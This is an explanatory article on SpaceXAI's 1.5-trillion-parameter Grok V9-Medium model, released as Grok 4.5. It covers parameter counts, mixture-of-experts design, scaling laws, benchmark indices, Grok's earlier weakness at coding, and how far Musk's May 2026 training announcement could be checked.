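# Grok V9-Medium: Musk's 1.5-trillion-parameter model, from announcement to results

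## What a parameter count says about a model

Grok V9-Medium is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code by predicting one small piece after another. It was made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, which has been called SpaceXAI since mid-2026 and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. On 25 May 2026 Musk posted that the model had finished its main training. The public got it on 8 July in a product called Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained jointly with Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. V9-Medium has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model Grok ran on in May. How much one can infer from that number depends on how language models work and how companies make them.

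A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies it by parameters, adds up the products and passes the result on. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately and in large models usually holds most of the parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, and so is the output. Training sets their values, because engineers could not set 1.5 trillion (1.5T) of them by hand.

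### How a model is made

A model card is a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists the model's training stages in order: pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining is the main training run and uses by far the most text. The software takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It does this over trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss, and lower is better. The result is a foundation model, or base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions in the same style, because both are plausible continuations.

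Midtraining, or supplemental training, continues the same process on a smaller set of selected data. For Grok 4.5, that data included anonymised records of people's work in Cursor. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, from which it learns the form of a helpful reply.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it an answer to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. In coding, the grader can simply be a set of tests that the program must pass. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that training used hundreds of thousands of such tasks, most of them multi-step software engineering and other technical work, and that some attempts ran for many hours.

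"Finished training" can therefore mean different things. If only the main run and the supplemental training are complete, the developer has a foundation model. Its parameter count is final, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally change the parameters' values, not their number. It also has most of the factual knowledge it will have. But a coding assistant has to read an unfamiliar codebase, run the tests, detect its own mistakes and try again, and a model develops much of that ability in the later phases. Musk used the word "finished" in his post of 25 May, when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were still to come. A team can nearly always run more reinforcement learning, so the release date depends partly on when it decides to stop.

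### Total and active parameters

In the simplest design, which engineers call dense, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Grok 4.5 has a different design, a mixture of experts, as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* confirmed at release. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), a paper on scaling up models of this type, sets out the mechanism. In place of one feed-forward network, a layer has a collection of them, the experts, plus a small component called a router. For each token the router activates the few experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The next token may go to different ones. (The word "expert" suggests a specialist in law or chemistry. The division of labour that training arrives at is usually nothing so tidy.)

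Such a model has two sizes. The total counts everything. The active parameters are those that any one token passes through, and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts them like this, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers:

$$N_a = L\,P_{\text{attn}} + L_d\,P_{\text{dense}} + L_m\,(P_{\text{chosen}} + P_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, all of which have attention. $L_d$ of them have an ordinary feed-forward network and $L_m$ have experts. $P_{\text{chosen}}$ covers the experts that the router picks in one layer, and $P_{\text{shared}}$ covers any expert that every token goes through.

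A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, lists a small coding model from Cohere with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro is close to V9-Medium in total size. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3 percent, are active. For Mixtral 8x22B, a model from 2024, the agency lists 141 billion parameters, of which 39 billion, or 28 percent, are active.

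The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The router may send the next token to any expert, and a server handles many users' tokens at once, so all the experts have to stay in fast memory, even when idle. The active parameter count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A developer with enough memory can therefore triple a model's total size without tripling the work per token.

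### What 1.5 trillion parameters take up

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Nvidia's technical description of the chip, properly called Blackwell Ultra, lists 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Its product page for the 72-chip rack gives the same figure.

A common format stores each parameter in one byte, so 1.5T parameters take up 1,500 GB. With 288 GB of memory per chip, the model needs at least six chips to hold its parameters. A 0.5T model takes up 500 GB and fits on two.

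At half a byte per parameter the figures drop to 750 GB and 250 GB, which means three chips and one. That is slightly too kind. Nvidia's half-byte format, NVFP4, stores an extra one-byte scaling factor for every block of 16 values, and by Nvidia's own estimate it saves a factor of about 1.8 over one-byte storage instead of a full 2. With the scaling factors included, the larger model comes to about 844 GB and the smaller to about 281 GB. On paper that is still three chips and one. But SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the usable memory at 278 GB per chip, and at that figure neither model quite fits, so the counts go up to four and two. (At one byte per parameter the usable figure changes nothing: six and two.)

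These are minimums for the parameters alone. A running model also stores intermediate results for each conversation in progress, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. Grok 4.5 accepts up to 500,000 tokens at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Still, a full rack has about 20 terabytes of chip memory, and V9-Medium's parameters, at one byte each, would take up less than a tenth of it.

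The tripling in size would have been harder to accommodate on older hardware. The crypto news site Coinlive, relaying posts by Musk, reported that the 0.5T model ran on Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, and that the company had optimised V9 for Blackwell. The original Hopper chip, the H100, has 80 GB of memory. A standard server with eight of them has 640 GB, enough for a 0.5T model at one byte per parameter with room to spare. A 1.5T model would need 19 such chips, more than two servers' worth. The larger parameter count therefore partly reflects the arrival of better hardware.

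### Why the training effort is unknown

There is a rule of thumb for how much computation a training run takes. For a dense model,

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. The six is easy to account for. Running a token through the model costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust that parameter costs roughly twice as much again. *LLaDA MoE v2* attributes the formula to papers from 2020 and 2022 and points out that it assumes every parameter works on every token. In a mixture of experts most of them don't, so $N$ has to be the active count.

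Neither input is public for V9-Medium. The launch posts from SpaceXAI and Cursor and the training section of the model card all omit the active parameter count. European Union law requires a summary of training data, but SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives only a range for the number of text tokens. The company ticked the highest box, more than 10 trillion, which has no upper limit.

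Suppose V9-Medium was trained on 10 trillion tokens. If it activates 3.1 percent of its parameters, as DeepSeek V4-Pro does, about 46 billion are active and training took some $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If it activates 28 percent, as Mixtral did, training took about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, nine times as much. Training on 30 trillion tokens would triple either figure. An estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten or more, even before counting reinforcement learning. The comparison with the older model is also uncertain, since three times the parameters could have meant hardly any more computation per token, three times as much, or a good deal more than that.

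### Why size does not settle ability

Researchers have studied the effect of size for years by training families of models and fitting curves to the results. They call the curves scaling laws. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives the short history. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of dense models falls along a smooth power law as size, data and computation grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the 2022 study known as Chinchilla, argued that a developer with a fixed budget should increase model and data together. The Chinchilla curve has this form:

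$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

The researchers fit the constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $e$ to their experiments, and $e$ is the lower limit on the loss, however large the model and its training data. Tripling the parameter count $N$ shrinks $a/N^{\alpha}$ but doesn't change $b/D^{\beta}$, which depends on the amount of training data $D$. Increasing a model's size much faster than its training data therefore brings diminishing returns.

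For mixtures of experts the curve needs more terms. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) takes $N$ as the total parameter count and adds a measure of sparsity, $S$, which is roughly the share of the model that sits out each token:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{j}{(1-S)^{\delta}N^{\gamma}} + e$$

At every compute budget tested in the paper, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fits a law in which more sparsity makes the loss worse. The two results are compatible because that law holds the total number of parameters fixed, so a sparser model uses less computation per token. When computation is fixed instead, a sparser model can have more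 total parameters, which lower the loss by more than the sparsity raises it.

*Towards Principled Design* also offers some support for quoting the total parameter count. The total alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in performance among the paper's models, and the active count alone for 64 percent. Adding sparsity as a second predictor raised those figures to 98 and 94 percent. So if a company publishes only one of the two sizes, the total is more useful. The fitted effect is modest, though. Loss scales as the total raised to the power −0.052, so tripling the total with everything else unchanged lowers loss by about 5.5 percent. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and nobody has a dependable formula for predicting one from the other.

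Experiments like these try to vary size while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Competing companies have no reason to do so, and the link between size and performance is weaker across their models. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. A version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7T parameters, more than sixty times as many, scored one point higher. Data, training method and reinforcement learning had evidently made up for nearly all of the difference in size, at least on what that index tests. Size does seem to improve factual knowledge fairly reliably. Artificial Analysis notes in its post on Grok 4.5 that larger models commonly know more and are also more confident in what they know, which is not always an advantage.

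According to Coinlive, Musk said V9-Medium improved on V8 through cleaner data and better training methods as well as scale. SpaceXAI wrote at the launch that it had invested heavily in filtering and selecting data, "beyond raw token volume". Later training added the Cursor data and reinforcement learning. The published figures are not enough to work out how much the extra trillion parameters contributed to any coding improvement in Grok 4.5 over its predecessor.

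### Foundation models and product names

SpaceXAI names its foundation models separately from its public products. A foundation model name such as V9-Medium gives a generation and a size class, while product names such as Grok 4.5 are numbered independently.

| Foundation model | Parameters | Products |
|---|---|---|
| V8-small | 0.5T | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 |
| V9-Medium | 1.5T | Grok 4.5 |

Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Musk described Grok 4.5 as built on the 1.5T V9 foundation, which links it to V9-Medium. Coinlive, which calls Grok 4.20 "V4.2", reports that it is built on the V8 foundation, with about 0.5T parameters. Linking Grok 4.3 to V8-small takes a little inference. Musk's roadmap in ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* lists Grok 4.3 at 0.5T, Artificial Analysis calls Grok 4.5 three times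 larger than its predecessor, and V8-small handled all Grok traffic in May 2026, when Grok 4.3 was available.

The journalist Maria Deutscher (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that AI companies often reuse a base model across releases. A new product number may therefore mean a new base model or only more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the old one.

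### Benchmarks, harnesses and indices

Since size is a weak guide to ability, people compare models by testing them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It might, for instance, measure what share of a few hundred software bugs a model fixes on the first attempt. The model works inside a harness, the software that lets it read files, run commands and use tools, and a good harness can raise its score considerably. The Grok 4.5 model card has results for two versions of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. For version 1.0, each model ran in its own developer's harness, and for version 1.1, all of them ran in a common one, mini-swe-agent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the rival company Anthropic, rose from 55.8 percent on version 1.0 to 59 percent on version 1.1, while Grok 4.5's score fell. Both the benchmark and the harness had changed, so it is impossible to tell from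 the scores alone which change was responsible.

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average that Artificial Analysis revises often. When the leading models all get nearly everything right on a test, it no longer separates them, so the company replaces it with a harder one. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 73 on version 3 of the index and 50 or below on version 4.0, though the models had not got worse. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that every test that made up version 4.1 in June 2026 had been altered or removed by the November version.

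Smaller revisions also change scores. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a 54 in July 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its successor, Grok 4.6, a 61 and called that a gain of 5 points, which implies a score of 56 for Grok 4.5. The likely reason is a minor update a few days earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that more robust grading in that update had raised scores slightly. The 54 and the 61 are on different scales, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains a public gallery of model designs, keeps the scores from each version in separate fields and enters "N/A" where a model has an old score but no new one.

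## Grok and its weakness in coding before May 2026

Musk's announcement compared V9-Medium with V8-small, the 0.5-trillion-parameter model then in use. By most accounts, an earlier Grok was larger than either. In the ten months before the announcement, xAI had made Grok cheaper and improved its results on general tests. But some engineers in Musk's companies preferred other firms' models for writing code.

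### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.3

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and at launch it led the field. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Its coding results were mixed. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays three of them from Artificial Analysis. Grok 4 beat Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems. It finished behind OpenAI's small o4-mini on SciCode, which covers scientific programming, and fourth on HumanEval, which asks for short functions. None of these tests requires a model to find its way around a large existing codebase.

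Grok 4.1 followed in November 2025, Grok 4.20 reached developers in March 2026 and Grok 4.3 came out in April.

| Model | Release | Reported size | Index, version 4.0 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.7T or 3T | 42 | $3 / $15 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | unknown | – | – |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.5T | 48 | $2 / $6 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 0.5T | 53 | $1.25 / $2.50 |

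### How large the earlier models were

The sizes in the table are all second-hand, and the two for Grok 4 conflict. DeepLearning.AI's article gives 1.7 trillion parameters without a source and lists "architectural details" among the things xAI had not disclosed, so it is unclear where the number came from.

The 3T figure comes from Musk, who told investors at a Baron Capital conference in November 2025 that the planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. That was double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The 3T figure seems the better supported of the two, because Musk was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the size of the older models, which would have made the new one look like a smaller step. However, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June for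 the company's stock market listing, states that the next models should scale toward "multiple trillions of parameters" and that this could bring a step change in reasoning. That would be a strange prediction if Grok already had 3 trillion parameters in 2025, but it makes sense if the company's current model had half a trillion.

V9-Medium was smaller than Grok 4 on either figure, with 88 percent as many parameters if Grok 4 had 1.7T and half as many if it had 3T. Musk's "three times" was correct relative to V8-small, but the company was at least partly returning to a size it had used before.

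The 0.5T figures for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 both come from Musk's posts. *xAI's Grok 4.2 at 0.5T Params* (gentic.news, 2026) gives the same figure for Grok 4.20, but it adds little because the site labels the article as AI-generated and the figure comes from a tweet by the AI researcher Rohan Paul. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no parameter count. According to BestHub, Musk's April roadmap also scheduled a 1T Grok 4.4 for early May and the 1.5T Grok 4.5 for three weeks later. V8-small was still handling all the traffic on 25 May, so the 1T model had not replaced it on schedule.

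Neither Musk nor the company seems to have explained why Grok shrank. The most likely reason is cost. At one byte per parameter, a 3T model needs five standard H100 servers, while a 0.5T model needs only one. The price of a million output tokens fell along with the reported size, from $15 for Grok 4 to $6 for Grok 4.20. SpaceX argues in its filing that a lower cost per token lets a company train more often and serve more users, although it is discussing AI in general, not V8-small. A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation, because by the spring of 2026 the company had enough spare capacity to rent out an entire data centre.

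### Independent scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Grok 4 scores 42 on that version, nine points lower. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 48. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were by then at 57, again nine points ahead.

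If the reported sizes are right, though, it had done so with a model less than a third the size of Grok 4, and perhaps only a sixth. The new model was also much cheaper to use. Running the whole index cost $484, roughly 70 percent less than for Grok 4, according to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), which retells Artificial Analysis' results. The savings came from lower prices and shorter outputs.

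Grok 4.20 did set one record, on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it declined to answer 78 percent instead of giving a wrong answer. This share, called the non-hallucination rate, was the highest of any model tested. The rate leaves out correct answers, so a model can score well while answering few questions correctly. For example, a model that got only 30 of 100 questions right would match Grok 4.20's rate if it declined to answer about 55 of the other 70 and got about 15 wrong.

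xAI's own tests point the same way. The company gave its models very hard exam questions and asked for a percentage of confidence with each answer. It sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The resulting error, which is zero for a model that judges itself perfectly, fell from 0.58 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.20.

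Grok 4.3 scored 53, four points more than the latest version of Grok 4.20, while the leading models were at 57 to 60. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reports that the largest gain was on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks. It uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Grok 4.3 reached 1,500, up from 1,179, and trailed GPT-5.5 by 276 points. The standard formula turns that into an expected win rate:

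$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{276/400}} \approx 0.17$$

Grok 4.3's work would win a direct comparison about one time in six. Its 321-point gain is still large, and if Grok 4.20 and 4.3 really are both built on V8-small, xAI achieved it without adding parameters. Grok 4.3 also answered 8 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly, but its non-hallucination rate fell by 8 points, so Grok 4.20 kept the record.

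### Coding

The overall index covers much besides coding, but LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 Beta* republishes the separate coding results from Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 scored 40.9 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model carries out difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer, and 44.7 percent on SciCode. Both tests are hard, so these scores don't show that Grok was behind without rivals' scores for comparison.

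More direct evidence came from employees of Musk's own companies, who could choose their tools and had good reason to choose Grok. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, and that some xAI staff were coding with alternatives such as Anthropic's Claude. (The gamble is SpaceX's deal with Cursor.) Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and "some" could mean a few people or many. Still, xAI had spent months trying to sell Grok to businesses as a coding tool, and it should have been able to persuade its own employees to use it.

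Few other businesses were using Grok either. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* cites an Enterprise Technology Research study in which 7 percent of companies were actively using it. That figure covers all uses, so it is only indirect evidence about coding.

Grok did far better in ordinary conversation. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, xAI's best model scored 1,495 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic led with 1,503, and Google and OpenAI were behind xAI. By the Elo formula, an 8-point gap means voters would prefer xAI's model to Anthropic's about 49 percent of the time.

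A model can be nearly level with its rivals in chat but well behind in coding because mistakes compound over a long coding task. Arena voters judge replies, and a slightly weaker reply is still decent. An agent working on a codebase takes dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 61 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that drops to 36 percent. Real agents can go back and fix errors, so these success rates are too low, but they show how a small weakness can grow over a long task.

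### Downloads and users

Grok's app was also becoming less popular, though probably for other reasons. Social Media Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on AppMagic data, reports that downloads fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April. The January peak coincided with a surge in people using Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and part of the decline came from that surge ending. X, Musk's social network, had limited some of Grok's functions to paying users after the surge began. *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (Aaj News, 2026) cites Similarweb figures showing that the app's average daily users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. Over the first four months of the year, it fell from second to fifth among chatbot apps.

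Other figures show Grok's use growing. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* found that daily use worldwide rose 56 percent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026. SpaceX reported 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of March, up from 89 million at the end of December. These figures can be consistent with the earlier ones, because they stop before April and SpaceX's include people who use Grok inside X. None of the figures counts programmers separately.

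### A company in pieces

While Grok was struggling with coding, Musk was restructuring its maker, xAI, and co-founders were leaving. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) reported SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which took effect on 2 February. By 11 February, half of the founding team had left, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that Musk presented staff with a new structure that same day, with one of its four areas devoted to coding. A month later, on the day co-founder Guodong Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Fifthrow's *From xAI to SpaceXAI*, a business blog post that relies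 on other websites, reports that all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March.

On 6 May Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX" (quoted in Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026).

SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and AI was central to its pitch. The company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. But its AI division, which includes X, made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The division brought in $818 million, about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue. Without it, SpaceX would have had an operating profit. AI also accounted for $7.7 billion of capital spending in that period, roughly three-quarters of the total. SpaceX therefore had a lot to gain from a Grok that businesses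 would pay to use for coding.

On 6 May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, who said the site had "capacity that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios also cites a report by The Information that the company was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential, and adds that nobody outside knew how much of this was due to weak demand and how much to inefficiency.

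Anthropic and SpaceX did not at first disclose the terms of their computing deal, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted, but SpaceX's listing documents later did. A commenter in cachecow's Hacker News thread, *SpaceX S-1*, quoted the clause, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee while capacity ramped up in May and June. At the full rate, Anthropic, whose coding model some xAI staff preferred to their own, would pay $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI division took in during 2025.

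SpaceXAI kept working at Colossus 2, its newer and larger site, although the clause also gave Anthropic some capacity there. According to gentic.news, SpaceXAI had seven models in training there in April, ranging from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

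## What Musk announced on 25 May 2026

Two of the seven models in training at Colossus 2 had 1.5 trillion parameters, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), a post on the software company's blog. V9-Medium was presumably one of the two. At 05:48 UTC on 25 May, still Sunday evening in California, Musk posted on X that V9-Medium had finished training. BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*, from a Tesla accessories shop that also publishes news, records the time and lists Musk's post as its only source. Other outlets also seem to have relied only on his post.

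The post and the reports of it contain eight claims that an outsider might have wanted to check.

| Claim | Could an outsider check it on 25 May? |
|---|---|
| The main training run was over | No |
| The model had 1.5T parameters | No |
| Its evaluations looked good | No |
| Supplemental training had included a lot of Cursor data, with more to come | Only that SpaceX and Cursor had a deal |
| Fine-tuning was under way | No |
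| Reinforcement learning would start within days | No |
| The public would get the model in two to three weeks | Only by waiting |
| It would be much better than V8-small at hard coding tasks | Only how good V8-small was |

Musk's claims about the stages of training are the easiest to believe, even though nobody outside the company could see the work. He gave the stages in their usual order, and SpaceXAI released a finished product about six weeks later, so the main run is unlikely to have ended much later than he said. His only claim with a deadline was the release window of 8 to 15 June, which SpaceXAI missed by about three weeks.

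The claim about evaluations contained little information. None of the reports on the post mentions a specific test, a score or a rival model for comparison. Fine-tuning had also only just begun. At that stage a developer can measure the model's loss on code it has not seen before, or give it short problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. Even very good results on these tests would show little about performance on long coding tasks, which programmers cared about, because that depends heavily on reinforcement learning. Musk also had a reason to sound optimistic, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public.

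### The comparison with V8-small

Outsiders had some information about the older model's coding from Artificial Analysis's published scores for Grok 4.20, which ran on V8-small, and from programmers' own experience. OraCore's *5 Grok updates that change how I code* complained that Grok would answer fast and confidently and then "quietly fall apart" in a real workflow.

Musk was nearly as critical. *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, a report from the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart, relays his view that V8-small's training data had serious deficiencies in quality, subject coverage and mix. He had made a similar complaint earlier in the spring, when, according to MindStudio, he called Grok 4.2 "just 0.5t" and "missing some important training data".

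If that was right, V8-small was easy to beat. Fixing the data alone should have brought some improvement, and V9-Medium also had three times the parameters. The claim of a major improvement was therefore plausible but modest, because a model could be far better than V8-small at hard coding tasks and still be behind the Claude models that some of Musk's engineers preferred.

According to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, a blog post from a directory of AI tools, V8-small was serving all of Grok's production traffic. But Machine Heart reports that Grok Build, a coding agent Musk had recently launched, ran on a different model, grok-code-fast-1. Musk may not have been counting Grok Build, or may have used "all" loosely. If Machine Heart is right, an improvement over V8-small would not necessarily have meant the same improvement for people using Grok Build.

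### The order of the May posts

Two of Musk's posts seem to contradict each other about the Cursor data. In his main post, on 25 May, he wrote that it was already included. In another post, which Coinlive relayed and which described V9's cleaner data and Blackwell design, he wrote that the early results did not yet include it.

The two statements are compatible if the Coinlive one came first, and a third report suggests that it did. AI CERTs' *xAI's Grok V9 Fuels Next Frontier Models Race*, which appeared around 18 May, describes the main run as complete and the Cursor stage as the next step. According to the report, Musk estimated that the Cursor stage would take roughly a week and that the public release would follow three to four weeks after that.

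The article from AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, is a weak source. It carries a disclaimer that some content may be AI-generated, and it lists Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, among Grok's current competitors. But its schedule matches Musk's announcement. A week from 18 May is 25 May, the day he announced that training had finished, and the article came out before then, so its schedule could not have been adjusted to fit.

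Most likely, the main run ended by about 18 May, the company got its first results, the Cursor stage took up the following week, and Musk posted when it was over. If so, "finished" covered both the main run and a first round of Cursor data. It is unclear whether the evaluations he mentioned on 25 May were run before or after that round. If they were run before it, they did not reflect the Cursor data, which was supposed to help most with coding.

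Musk's forecasts for the 1.5T model moved. His April roadmap had put it in late May, according to the dates ITPUB gives. The schedule in AI CERTs' article implies a release between 15 and 22 June. On 25 May, when fine-tuning had barely started and reinforcement learning was still to come, Musk named a window a week earlier than those June dates.

### Where the 1.5T figure comes from

The 1.5-trillion-parameter figure comes from Musk. He gave it in his April roadmap, in his post of 25 May and again in late June, but his repeating it doesn't independently confirm the size. Artificial Analysis also credited the number to Musk when it wrote about Grok 4.5 in July. SpaceXAI had published its launch post and model card by then, and a testing company would probably have cited one of them if it had given a size.

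SpaceX's stock market filing, nine days after the post, gives only a direction for future models, "multiple trillions of parameters". A 1.5-trillion-parameter model would fit that description only loosely.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Developer Tools News*, a June briefing, labelled the announcement a vendor claim and questioned whether 1.5T referred to parameters or training tokens. Companies quote both in trillions, but here the figure means parameters. Musk compared it with V8-small's 0.5T as a measure of model size. SpaceXAI's later summary of its training data lists more than 10 trillion text tokens, which rules out the other reading.

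Outsiders cannot count the parameters of a model that runs on the company's own servers. Users see its speed and price, but speed depends largely on the active parameters and the hardware, and the company can set any price it likes. Outsiders could count the parameters if the company published the weights, the file of trained parameter values. Musk promised to publish V8-small's weights by the end of 2026, which would let outsiders check that model's 0.5 trillion parameters, the baseline for "three times larger", but not V9-Medium's 1.5 trillion.

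The figure is plausible, since DeepSeek V4-Pro is about the same size and SpaceXAI had the chips to train and run such a model. But it is a round number from one person, so the true count could be somewhat higher or lower.

### How commentators took it

Some of the favourable coverage relied on the model's size. BASENOR wrote that a threefold increase in parameters typically brings stronger reasoning and better performance on complex tasks. Experiments on mixtures of experts did find a gain from tripling the total parameters alone, but it was modest. The trade publication R&D World had already suggested that the training run for the much larger Grok 5 might mark the peak of an era of "Naïve Scaling". ITPUB's April report on Musk's roadmap cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, for the view that more parameters do not guarantee better reasoning or planning.

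The Cursor data described in Machine Heart's report was a better reason for optimism. Most code on the internet is finished, but Cursor's records show developers writing code, finding that it fails and fixing it, as a coding agent has to do. The data is therefore directly relevant to Grok's known weakness, whereas a larger parameter count is a general improvement. But the report gave no figure more precise than "a large amount" of data, and in May it was impossible to tell how much the data would help.

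The sceptics' strongest doubts were about the schedule. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) cautioned on 9 June that a model that has finished training may not have been released, passed independent tests or been shown to be safe. It called mid-June "a target, not a guarantee" and noted that Musk's timelines often slip.

On 1 May, MindStudio had proposed a test for the roadmap: if the 1T Grok 4.4 arrived on time, the later dates would become credible, and if it slipped, readers should reconsider all of them. Musk's statement that V8-small was serving Grok's traffic suggests that Grok 4.4 had not arrived by 25 May. Under MindStudio's test, this was a reason to doubt that V9-Medium was two weeks away, though not that it existed.

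### Reports that went wrong

V9-Medium and Grok 5 were separate models, though they were easy to confuse. Musk had told investors in November 2025 to expect Grok 5 in early 2026, as IBTimes UK reported, so it was overdue by May, and BASENOR's article called V9-Medium the company's "next flagship AI model". But Grok 5 was to have 6 trillion parameters, four times as many as V9-Medium. MindStudio's post lists the 1.5T and 6T models separately among seven models, and Aixploria's post says explicitly that V9-Medium was not Grok 5. The release of V9-Medium in July as Grok 4.5 confirmed this.

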